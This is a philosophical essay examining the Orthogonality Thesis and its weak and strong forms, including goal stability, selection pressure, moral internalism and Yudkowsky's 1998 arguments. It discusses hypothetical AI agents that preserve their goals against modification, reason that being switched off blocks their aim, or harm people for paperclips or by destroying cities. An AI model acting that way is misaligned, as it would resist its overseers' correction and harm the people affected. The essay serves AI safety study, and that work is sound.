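Yudkowsky attributes to Paul Christiano the suggestion that only some tractable goals may be stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. This suggestion is a greater threat to both forms. The size of the threat depends on how much harder it is for a machine to check that a new version of itself still serves real paperclips than to check a reading on a counter.

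Suppose a machine that cares about its paperclip counter can safely retrain itself every day, while a machine that cares about real paperclips has to spend a year checking each new version. The second machine would improve far more slowly because of its goal, so the strong form would be false. The weak form would still be true, because the machine would still be making paperclips.

The problem would refute the weak form only if it persisted in every possible design, however much checking was done, including designs that never retrain themselves. Christiano's suggestion does not go that far, because it concerns powerful systems with realistic limits on their computation. Tiling agents, which can keep any goal in theory but need enormous computing time, suggest how the weak form could be true here and the strong form false. If no design could keep a goal of making real paperclips with less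 computation, keeping that goal would be possible but would take an absurd amount of computation.

Such a limit also would not necessarily favour goals that people like. Yudkowsky notes that friendly goals might be among the unstable ones, so he regards the suggestion as bad news for AI safety.

### Does intelligence need values that evolved with it?

Heylighen raises a more basic objection in his August 2026 paper on the origin of values. He denies that there is a neutral search procedure that a designer could connect to a goal. In animals, knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival. An animal's vision, for instance, picks out dangers and opportunities and largely filters out the rest of its surroundings. Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs a similar filter, because it would otherwise run into the frame problem.

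He illustrates this with arithmetic. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives about 4 × 10^88 (30^60) possible sequences. A language model that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers. Language models avoid searching through all of these by predicting which words would plausibly come next. Their predictions depend on the texts they learned from, and the people who wrote those texts mostly had ordinary moral values.

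Suppose someone asks a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. Heylighen says that even a very intelligent model would never propose using human bodies as raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes this a plausible next step. A company could try to force the model to care only about paperclips, but he thinks this would make it less flexible and creative, and so worse at making paperclips. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models.

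Chess is an awkward example for him. Computers play it far better than people while examining only a tiny fraction of those 4 × 10^88 sequences. They select which moves to examine, as he says any intelligence must, but they do so for the single goal of winning. An agent may therefore need to know what is relevant without needing human values, at least in a world as limited as a chessboard.

Emergent misalignment is also evidence against such a close tie between knowledge and values. Most of the models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned gave more harmful answers but kept nearly all their general ability, although it is doubtful that they acquired goals.

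Heylighen may have identified a real disadvantage of unusual goals. An agent with such a goal might need a long process of selection to develop a good sense of what is relevant to it, whereas a system that learns from human writing gets a sense of what matters to people with almost no extra work. But our sense of relevance evolved for survival, and we could still use it to make paperclips for aliens.

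Heylighen's conclusion about language models doesn't refute the weak form, because it concerns only one kind of system. He also concedes that if people let AI agents copy themselves and the copies varied, selection could give them values that conflict with ours, and they might compete with us for electricity. So he accepts that intelligent agents could have values very unlike human ones, but he rejects the picture of an intelligent agent governed by one rigid goal.

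### Would competition eliminate paperclip makers?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026 by an author using the name lumpenspace, is mainly about selection among agents. In it, lumpenspace concedes that a paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality, but disputes that a reflective, self-improving intelligence would stay bound to a trivial goal it happened to acquire in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself, because intelligence is useful in every environment.

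A shorter essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, contains a simpler version of the argument. An AI that did not spend resources on useless paperclips would become better at surviving than one that did, and would eventually displace it. The essay compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

The simpler version leaves out that a paperclip maker can wait, as the three-day agent does. Until it started making paperclips, it would grow as fast as a rival that wanted only machines.

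Lumpenspace's version is harder to answer because it concerns the extra work a goal adds to thinking. A paperclip maker has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Even a small slowdown would compound. If one agent triples its machines every day and the paperclip maker multiplies its own by 2.85, which is 5% less, the paperclip maker will have about 21% as many machines after 30 days and less than 1% as many after 100.

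It is not obvious that the disadvantage would be anywhere near 5%. To bring titanium from a distant planet, a paperclip maker needs a probe, and to build the probe it may need rails to carry materials around a factory. An agent that only wants to hoard titanium needs the same probe and rails. Both agents do most of their thinking about the engineering, and both have to check that each step does not spoil later ones. They differ only in what they do with the titanium at the end. Lumpenspace grants that a paperclip maker can do research and gather resources without valuing them for their own sake, but doubts that its motives would hold up through reflection, new concepts and surprises.

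A reader of the essay replied that both the weak and strong forms are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch, not which minds arise under competition. The reader thought it trivially true that competition makes some goals more likely than others. Lumpenspace answered that the strong thesis says intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and that this was the claim in dispute.

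By Yudkowsky's definitions, the reader is right about most of the argument. An agent can lose a competition for many reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its thinking, such as starting late or having fewer allies. But the effort of maintaining a goal would be a penalty in the sense that the strong form denies. If lumpenspace could show that every possible paperclip maker must make this effort, the strong form would be false even in a world without rivals. The essay gives reasons to expect this effort, but it doesn't estimate how large it would be or prove that a better design could not avoid it.

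The claim about competition also has problems. Another reader pointed to ants, which are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Small agents that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might outcompete a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. But thinking uses energy, so selection should favour extra intelligence only where its benefits outweigh the energy it uses.

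It also matters who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal domestication. Developers and customers choose which systems to keep and may prefer docile ones, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way.

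Lumpenspace regards an agent with no rivals as the strongest objection to the essay. A paperclip maker might gain a decisive lead once and then prevent anyone else from competing with it. Lumpenspace replies that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict, all of which demand intelligence. One reader wondered how hard this would be, given that the largest organisations on Earth have tended to control a growing share of its resources. Lumpenspace cited Rome and the British Empire in reply, since both dominated their own worlds and still fell apart. On this view, a dominant agent must keep becoming more intelligent or break up into parts that will compete.

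The examples are weaker than they look, because empires consist of people with different aims who can rebel, while a single machine might be able to copy its goal exactly. An agent that keeps becoming more intelligent also need not give up the goal of making paperclips, since intelligence would help it make them. Lumpenspace concedes that the argument would be much less comforting if an agent could make a trivial goal permanent before competition could affect it.

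The weak form does not depend on who wins this dispute. A paperclip maker that ruled a planet for a thousand years and then fell apart would still have been an agent that optimised paperclips. So would one that lost to its first serious rival, if it had made paperclips competently until then.

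## Could moral understanding rule out agents with bad goals?

A slow, wasteful or short-lived paperclip maker is still a possible agent, so it is enough to establish the weak form. Some arguments from moral philosophy, if sound, would rule out any such agent, because they imply that a highly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are not worth killing for and would therefore change what it wanted.

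### The argument from moral knowledge

Häggström and Dung both examine a three-premise argument about superintelligence, an intellect far better than any human's at almost everything people care about.

1. There are objective moral truths, and one of them is that killing people to make paperclips is wrong.
2. Any superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Necessarily, anyone who knows that an action is wrong has a motive to avoid it that is strong enough to prevail.
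4. So no superintelligence would kill people to make paperclips.

The argument is valid and has three premises. The first is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The second denies moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know such truths. The third is a demanding version of moral internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

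Realism and internalism both have many defenders. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly split between internalism (41.18%) and externalism (44.80%), the view that someone can judge an act wrong and not care. The survey did not ask about scepticism, which Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates.

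These figures do not show how many people hold both views. If the two were unrelated, about 27% would (0.6535 × 0.4118), but Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. A recent example of a realist externalist is the philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose 2025 book defends a realist, anti-sceptical and externalist account of value, according to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). On such a view, there are moral truths and we can know them, but knowing them need not motivate us.

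Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the third premise. Dung describes conditional internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate people if they meet a condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. Other internalists think that stronger motives can override moral ones.

Suppose the agent with one machine and three days can make its 90 paperclips only by stealing parts from a hospital, and can make 60 without them. If its knowledge that the theft is wrong counts as much as 20 paperclips, the honest plan scores 80, which is less than 90, so the agent steals the parts. It would choose the honest plan if that knowledge counted as much as 40 paperclips, because the plan would then score 100. A large enough number of paperclips would outweigh a moral motive of any fixed strength, so the third premise requires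 a motive that no number of paperclips can outweigh.

The argument also does not apply to agents less intelligent than a superintelligence. A machine about as intelligent as a good factory manager would be enough to prove the weak form for paperclips. If the argument instead claimed that ordinary intelligence is enough to know that killing is wrong, its third premise would have to be true of people, some of whom do things they seem to know are wrong. The argument therefore mainly threatens the weak form's claim about goals that only a superintelligence could achieve.

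### Understanding morality without caring about it

Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Bostrom describes three ways the Orthogonality Thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. First, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, as when the three-day agent robs the hospital. Second, an agent could become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. It might plan superbly but lack another faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. Third, a machine might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, although its builders could still direct it at any goal they chose.

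An overriding desire contradicts the third premise, and a missing faculty contradicts the second. The alien machine is a problem for both premises, because "knows that theft is wrong" may not describe anything inside it. AIXI-tl gives this last possibility some support, since it is hard to see which of its estimates of future reward would be a moral belief. Bostrom offers these cases only as possibilities, and someone who accepts all three premises will reject them. But to refute the weak form, that person has to show that none of them is possible in any design.

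Dung's reply is more direct because he grants a strong version of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. He argues that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound advice, but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that the professor is really judging anything to be wrong. Some think the professor uses the word "wrong" as if in quotation marks, and others that the professor lacks the concept.

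In the same way, every bachelor is necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still marry, after which we no longer call him a bachelor.

Like the professor, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that its statement would not be a sincere moral judgement, which Dung notes is "not comforting".

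His reply points to an ambiguity in the word "know". If knowing that killing is wrong means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence would presumably know it, but the professor shows that this kind of knowledge need not motivate. If knowing also requires having the motive, the third premise is safe, but high intelligence no longer guarantees moral knowledge and the second premise needs a new defence. Internalism gives no reason to believe that a machine without moral motives would eventually get a moral question wrong, which a critic could claim, because that is a claim about what machines can learn.

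Yudkowsky agrees that the thesis conflicts with "universalist moral internalism", his name for the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate every being that understands it. He thinks most modern philosophers who call themselves internalists hold a weaker view, that part of what I claim when I call something right is that it motivates me. For those who hold the universalist view, he lists six ways to respond to an apparently brilliant paperclip maker, meaning one that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy.

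| Response | Consequence for the weak form |
| --- | --- |
| The reasoning about paperclip makers has a hidden flaw | Possibly fatal, if someone finds the flaw |
| The machine is not "intelligent", even if it builds Dyson spheres | None, because the machine can still do the same things |
| The machine does not "truly understand" what is right, even if it predicts exactly what people will say about it | None, for the same reason |
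| The machine must be less capable in some way | Fatal only if no such machine could pursue paperclips competently |
| Nothing is right, because a true moral argument would persuade everyone and none persuades this machine | None, because this accepts that the machine is possible |
| Understanding what is right does not in fact motivate everyone | None |

Only a hidden flaw or a loss of ability would count against the weak form, and showing either would require an argument about how machines work, not just a definition of "right" or "intelligent". Yudkowsky considers the nihilist response self-undermining. A paperclip maker would not give up paperclips on learning that they don't motivate everyone, so it would be odd for people to give up morality for that reason.

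A moral realist can therefore accept the weak form. Yudkowsky explains this by describing a paperclip maker that considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. When it writes new code for itself, it considers how many paperclips the code would lead to, not whether the code is justified. It does not disagree with us about the value of human life, because it does not evaluate human life at all. We could not learn from its behavior whether there are moral truths.

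### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept the Orthogonality Thesis for instrumental intelligence but reject a common argument that uses it. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such an AI could destroy humanity.

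Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning a greater degree of the broad intelligence humans have, while the second is about instrumental intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes give them up. A machine with far more general intelligence should be able to do the same. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

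Müller and Cannon also consider whether instrumental intelligence could be enough for both premises. Programs already play chess and Go far better than people, but they are harmless because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to take into account things outside the game that affect its chances of winning. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

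Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. Those who fear such machines suppose it could realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently suppose it could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think this limit on what the program could realise is arbitrary.

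The objection would refute the weak form if some tractable goals required general intelligence, and if general intelligence always led a machine to drop those goals. But in Müller and Cannon's example, a general withdraws from a battle because this helps to win the war, so she changes only an instrumental goal. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. Presumably the adult already cared more about their enjoyment than about winning. In both cases, someone revises a narrow goal because of a wider one they already have. A machine whose only final goal is to win at Go has no wider goal that could give it a reason to revise that one.

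Häggström makes a similar point in his reply to Müller and Cannon, who had listed four things a defender of the thesis might say about intelligent agents: that they cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would never revise their goals, or that they would revise them without acting on the new ones. Häggström rejects the claim that they cannot reflect, because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can. He also rejects the claim that they would not act on their revised goals, because an agent's goal is whatever it acts towards. He expects a superintelligence to reflect on its final goals at least sometimes but rarely change them, because it would have to judge any new goal by the one it already has.

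He also denies that the line between the Go program's possible thoughts is arbitrary. Calling a thought "accessible" to a machine might mean that the machine can consider whether the thought is true, or that it can conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can. But greater intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

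Häggström thinks the same may apply to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games won, and killing everyone doesn't change that number, the claim is false. If "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can see that the claim is true. But it has no motive to spare anyone, because it cares only about winning at Go.

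A moral realist will answer that Häggström has assumed the machine can judge only by its own goal. Häggström partly concedes this. He holds that a machine that gave up paperclips for a worthier goal never simply wanted paperclips, and he admits that this view has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible. The Tall Order would make such a goal impossible, so his reply to Müller and Cannon works only if the argument from moral knowledge fails.

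Müller and Cannon discuss two ways to repair the argument for catastrophe. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting, or that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon reply that nobody has justified the first claim, and that it is unclear whether the second describes a real possibility. The weak form does not require the first claim, and it requires the second to be true of only one possible machine, which would resemble Dung's professor.

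Still, people do reconsider their deepest goals, and a defender of the thesis should be able to explain why a machine might not. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this view, although they presumably still want to eat. Dung also suggests that the thesis may be true of AI systems and false of humans. Häggström thinks that people change their goals partly because they do not clearly know their final goals, which leaves them open to experiment and social pressure. If so, our flexibility may have little to do with our intelligence. These explanations are speculative, but any of them would allow for a machine that does not change its final goals.

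Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between the two extremes. Suppose a machine's goal changes as the machine reflects, until it settles. It could settle on almost any goal if the Orthogonality Thesis is true, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. In the intermediate case, there might be a limited number of goals it could settle on, some good and some terrible. The general weak form would then be false, because there would be some tractable goals that no superintelligent agent would keep, but bad goals would still be possible.

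Even the Tall Order might be bad for us. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality required as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have a strong moral reason to turn all available matter into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so it would have a reason to replace us.

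### Does learning about people bring morality with it?

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that learning to respond to ethical features of the world and learning to respond to evidence may have a common basis. If they do, designers could not easily remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. This argument does not depend on moral truths that motivate by themselves.

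Part of Railton's case comes from research on infants. Nothing in an infant's surroundings matters more to her than other people, so she has to learn to predict them. By nine months, infants can recognise other people's goals from their behaviour. Later, they learn that others may want, believe and see different things than they do. Children of three or four will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm. He argues that better prediction requires a child to represent other people's points of view in their own right, not just as copies of her own.

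Railton also considers people who lack ethical sensitivity. He cites research showing that psychopaths, despite their reputation for cold rationality, have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to picture bad outcomes, including bad outcomes for themselves. People with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and successful, but he argues that they exploit communities that others have built. In trust experiments, they are more likely to choose the strategy that economists call rational, which no known human community favours overall. He thinks general intelligence depends heavily on cooperation. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much sooner if they shared their data than if each used its own to compete with the rest.

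Railton's evidence makes it plausible that a machine that learned as children do would come to understand people's interests very well. But an agent can understand people's interests without caring about them. A good poker player, for example, works out what opponents are hoping for in order to beat them. Railton recognises this difference and says that an artificial system would also have to give other people's goals weight for their own sake when it makes decisions. The infant research helps to explain how a machine could model those goals, but it doesn't show that such a machine must give them any weight.

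Cooperation need not involve concern for others either. A thousand machines that all wanted the same paperclips would have no reason to hide data from one another, because each would value a paperclip equally no matter which machine made it. They would find it harder to cooperate with people, who might not trust them, but they could keep their promises whenever this led to more paperclips. The evidence about psychopaths is also limited to human brains, which share a design. One underlying problem may cause both psychopaths' lack of concern and their poor attention, and a machine need not have that problem.

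Dung notes that Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. If Railton is right, an immoral machine would be unlikely by default and might also be less capable. If every immoral machine were seriously impaired, the strong form would be false. The weak form would still be true as long as some impaired machine could pursue its goal competently, as some of Railton's Machiavellians apparently do.

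### Would a paperclip maker keep its goal?

A machine that was indifferent to morality might still change its goal if it could rewrite itself. The standard reply is that it would see this as a bad move. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would expect to kill people if he took it. Bostrom calls the general tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them.

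Suppose the three-day agent has nine machines on the second evening and could rewrite itself to want blankets instead of paperclips. If it keeps its goal, it makes 90 paperclips the next day. If it changes its goal, it makes 90 blankets and no paperclips. It still wants paperclips when it decides, so it compares 90 paperclips with none and keeps its goal.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* contains a general version of this argument, in which an agent that cares only about maximising a utility function will never choose an action it expects to alter that function. "Never" is too strong, given the threats and bargains that Miller and colleagues describe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to support the more cautious claim that even if an agent's basic desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them.

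Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Defenders of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can drop its goal without failing to take a required means to any goal it has.

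Their example is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time, because no one offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal by Tuesday.

A philosophical debate about what instrumental rationality requires makes this less strange than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" view, on which it is a mistake only to combine having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. A person can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end or dropping the belief. Critics object that these three ways do not all seem equally rational.

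The most obvious objection to Southan and colleagues is that an agent who gives up its goal makes the mistake before the goal is gone. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that it is irrational for her to decide not to press it, because when she decides, she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent it.

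Southan and colleagues accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself of the means she needs, for example by throwing away her paint. They make an exception when the means she gives up is the goal itself, because by the time she fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic replies that an agent is means-irrational if she doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not she later counts as having failed. That seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue, since the state of the wall doesn't depend on whether she will still care about it tomorrow.

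The dispute therefore depends on what it is to have a goal. Another participant in the discussion distinguishes two kinds of agent. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the state of the world on each day, V₀ the agent's present values, and V₁, V₂ and so on the values that it will have on each day. One kind of agent judges the whole future by its present values, and the other judges each day by the values it will have on that day:

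- present values: maximise E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …]
- changing values: maximise E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …]

The first kind of agent refuses to switch from paperclips to blankets, because it compares 90 paperclips with 0. The second kind is indifferent, because it considers 90 paperclips for an agent that wants paperclips as good as 90 blankets for an agent that wants blankets. The participant points out that agents of the second kind would want to give themselves goals that are very easy to achieve. For example, if a million specks of dust were lying on the factory floor, such an agent would rewrite itself to value specks of dust if it could.

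Southan answered that the argument does not depend on particular utility functions. Its conclusion is only that an AI would not be instrumentally irrational if it changed its goals, not that AIs will change them. Southan also agreed that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and found it plausible that AIs will judge the future by their present values, perhaps because people do roughly the same. But that prediction concerns the AIs we are likely to build, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to apply even to very alien ones.

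Gandhi is also an imperfect example. He presumably believes that murder is wrong, and Southan notes that such a belief might give an agent a separate reason not to become a murderer. A paperclip maker doesn't believe that failing to make paperclips is wrong, so Gandhi's refusal is only partial evidence about what it would do.

The weak form requires only that an agent that keeps its goal is possible, whether or not rationality requires agents to keep their goals. An agent that optimises paperclips searches for policies that lead to many of them. Policies that include giving up this goal usually lead to few paperclips, so the agent rejects them as it would any other bad plan, whatever philosophers conclude about Ronya.

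The agent does not need a reason to keep its goal, since it may be unable to change it. Southan correctly objects that this kind of constancy has nothing to do with instrumental convergence, but the weak form requires only that the agent keep its goal long enough to pursue it.

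## What does the weak form establish for AI safety?

If moral understanding does not rule out intelligent agents with bad goals, then we cannot rely on a machine's intelligence alone to make it behave well. A single possible exception would refute the claim that every highly intelligent agent would treat people decently, and the weak form provides one if at least one harmful goal is tractable. Many harmful goals are tractable. For example, rulers have paid armies to destroy cities, and the armies worked out how to do it. So a machine with the final goal of destroying cities is possible. A superintelligent mercenary could do the job too, so a superintelligent machine with that goal is also possible.

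The example of a machine that wants to destroy cities needs fewer premises than the paperclip maker, because such a machine is harmful whatever means it chooses. A paperclip maker harms people only if its plans take things they need, which depends on the means it would choose.

How much the exception matters depends on what an optimist claims. In a chapter of *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall argues that people have become better by becoming smarter, and that AIs will likewise "grow better and wiser than us". The city-destroying machine is a counterexample if he means every possible AI, but not if he is predicting what the AIs people actually develop will be like, because people may never build that machine.

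The same inference counts against pessimism. If being good to people is a tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it, so not every possible superintelligence would harm us. The condition is harder to meet here than for making paperclips, because someone paid to be good to eight billion people would have to decide what to do when their wishes conflict. If nobody could work that out, the weak form would not cover the goal. It would still cover narrower goals, such as ridding the world of malaria, although a machine with no other goal might do a lot of damage while pursuing it.

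### What designers can conclude

Yudkowsky says the thesis matters because it is a key premise for two propositions that bear on policy. One is that people could build a nice AI. The other is that they could try and fail, and the AI would not then automatically decide to be nice.

Both propositions go beyond the weak form. A nice AI may be possible even if nobody can find its design. The weak form also shows only that a failed attempt *could* leave an AI with a harmful goal. Some failures might be harmless, for example if the builders got the goal slightly wrong in a way that nobody minded.

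Armstrong thinks the thesis is relevant to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they have to work carefully to instil the goals they value. A real team will use particular methods that probably aim at a small part of the space of goals, so the size of the whole space is little help in predicting which goals its AI will have. Designers may also instil exactly the goals they intended and realise later that they wanted something else.

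He gives the example of a cruise missile. Nobody expects its trigger to block detonation in order to save lives, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. On his view, answering that requires knowing the bomb's goals, and knowing how intelligent it is would not be enough.

### Yudkowsky's argument of 1998

Yudkowsky himself once relied on the guarantee that the weak form refutes. In the late 1990s he wanted to bring about the Singularity, the creation of minds more intelligent than ours, as quickly as possible. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a message to an online mailing list, he was "still sure that the Powers [future superintelligences] will be ethical", but he no longer assumed that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms.

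That December, another member of the list, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked what logic had led him to this aim. Yudkowsky's reply of 3 December 1998 had three steps:

1. Start with no goals or values.
2. Either nothing has value or at least one goal does. If nothing has value, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility cannot affect a decision. We can therefore act as if some goal has value, without knowing which.
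3. Whatever that goal is, creating a superintelligence is a means to it.

In his summary of the argument, he claimed that a superintelligence could work out what life is for, and that it would then do what is right. The only support he offered for the second claim was "I don't see anything else for a superintelligence to do."

The weak form refutes the second claim by showing that a superintelligence could do something else, such as make paperclips. It does not address the rest of the argument, which concerns whether life has a meaning and whether a superintelligence could discover it.

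Some simple algebra shows how much depended on that claim. Let p be the probability that anything has value, and q the probability that a superintelligence would do what is right. Let g be the gain from creating one that does, and d the damage from creating one that does not. If nothing has value, the gain and the damage are both zero, so the expected value of creating a superintelligence is

p × [qg − (1 − q)d].

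If q is 1, this is pg, which is positive however small p is. That is why the argument seemed to work with almost no assumptions about morality. If q is less than 1, the result can be negative. For example, if the damage would be three times the gain, creating a superintelligence is worthwhile only if q is above 75%. Once harmful superintelligences are possible, the builders need some reason besides their machine's intelligence to think that q is high.

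Yudkowsky's other messages from that week show how heavily he relied on a high q. On 2 December he wrote that what mattered was that the intelligence exist, and that after that he had "handed over the responsibility" (1998). Dubrovsky asked how he knew that discovering the meaning of life would be good. Yudkowsky answered on 4 December that it is "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out whether life is good or bad and act on what it finds, which again assumes that it would act on its findings. In another message that day, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

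Bostrom, who was on the same list, disagreed more than a decade before he named the Orthogonality Thesis. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he did not see why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He thought a superintelligence should be able to tell good from bad but might not be motivated to act accordingly, so its designers should build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky replied on 6 December 1998 that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He feared the designers would get the values wrong. For instance, a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He wanted an AI that looked for correct moral answers instead of following a set people had given it.

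On 7 December 1998, Bostrom replied that a superintelligence could work out what our moral system requires, but that people would still have to give it a strong desire to live by that system. To reduce the risk of mistakes, he suggested safeguards such as a clause letting people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision.

Yudkowsky's fear was reasonable, and it resembles his later proposition that people could try to build a nice AI and fail. But his alternative had the same difficulty, because looking for correct moral answers and acting on them is itself a goal, and an AI might have a different one. Somebody would have to give the AI that goal and could make mistakes.

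Yudkowsky presented his early views at greater length in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000). He later called it "a bit obsolete" in light of his *Creating Friendly AI*, which treated an AI's benevolence as a matter of design. By December 2004, he was planning how to stop an AI from turning the solar system into paperclips. In a message that month, he said he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He partly blamed the people who had repeatedly told him, earlier in his life, that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had set him up to make the opposite mistake about AI.

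### Is the thesis too obvious to matter?

Nora Belrose calls the Orthogonality Thesis trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it. She thinks the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make it trivially true are unhelpful. She also argues that Bostrom would hardly have needed such a weak claim in *Superintelligence* unless he was treating what is possible as probable.

Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the thesis is obvious and says it is meant to be. He also agrees that people often cite it for stronger claims, such as that misaligned AI is likely, but he does not think this makes the thesis wrong. Armstrong had already written that someone who denies moral truths exist might find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defended it because the opposite view was surprisingly common.

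Yudkowsky's 1998 argument is a good example of the mistake that the thesis corrects, and a defender of the thesis has used it against Belrose. Someone who did not accept the thesis might rush to build a superintelligence, believing that it would discover the meaning of life and achieve it. A participant in that discussion replied that the old argument does not conflict with the thesis, because "the meaning of life" could be whatever goal the machine ended up with, including paperclips. Yudkowsky's original message rules out this reading because it assumed that moral questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinions. On that assumption, a machine's final goal would not be correct just because the machine had it.

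People could reject the old argument for other reasons. On the day the argument appeared, Emmanuel Charpentier (1998) compared it to Pascal's wager, which says we should believe in God because we lose nothing if he does not exist and gain heaven if he does. If this kind of reasoning is suspect, the second step fails regardless of what we assume about superintelligence. Someone could also deny that morality has objective answers, or doubt that a superintelligence would find them.

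Other critics grant that the thesis was useful in 1998 but think it is useless now. It is compatible with any probability that an AI will have bad goals, so people cannot use it to decide how much to spend on safety or whether to stop building AI. One reader pointed out that it might even encourage people to hurry, because if an AI can have any goal, they "just" need to build one that will improve the world.

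The critics are right that the weak form does not give a value for q. But people who think q must be 1 have no reason to estimate it, and some people still seem to think this. In a more recent online post, a reader looked for others who accepted Yudkowsky's early view and suggested that he had abandoned it for irrational reasons. That reader could learn something from the weak form, even if most AI safety researchers already know it.

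### When someone wants the harmful goal

If a team is trying to build a kind AI, the possibility of a cruel one matters only if the team might build it by mistake. The possibility matters much more if someone who can choose an AI's goal wants a harmful one, because then no mistake is needed.

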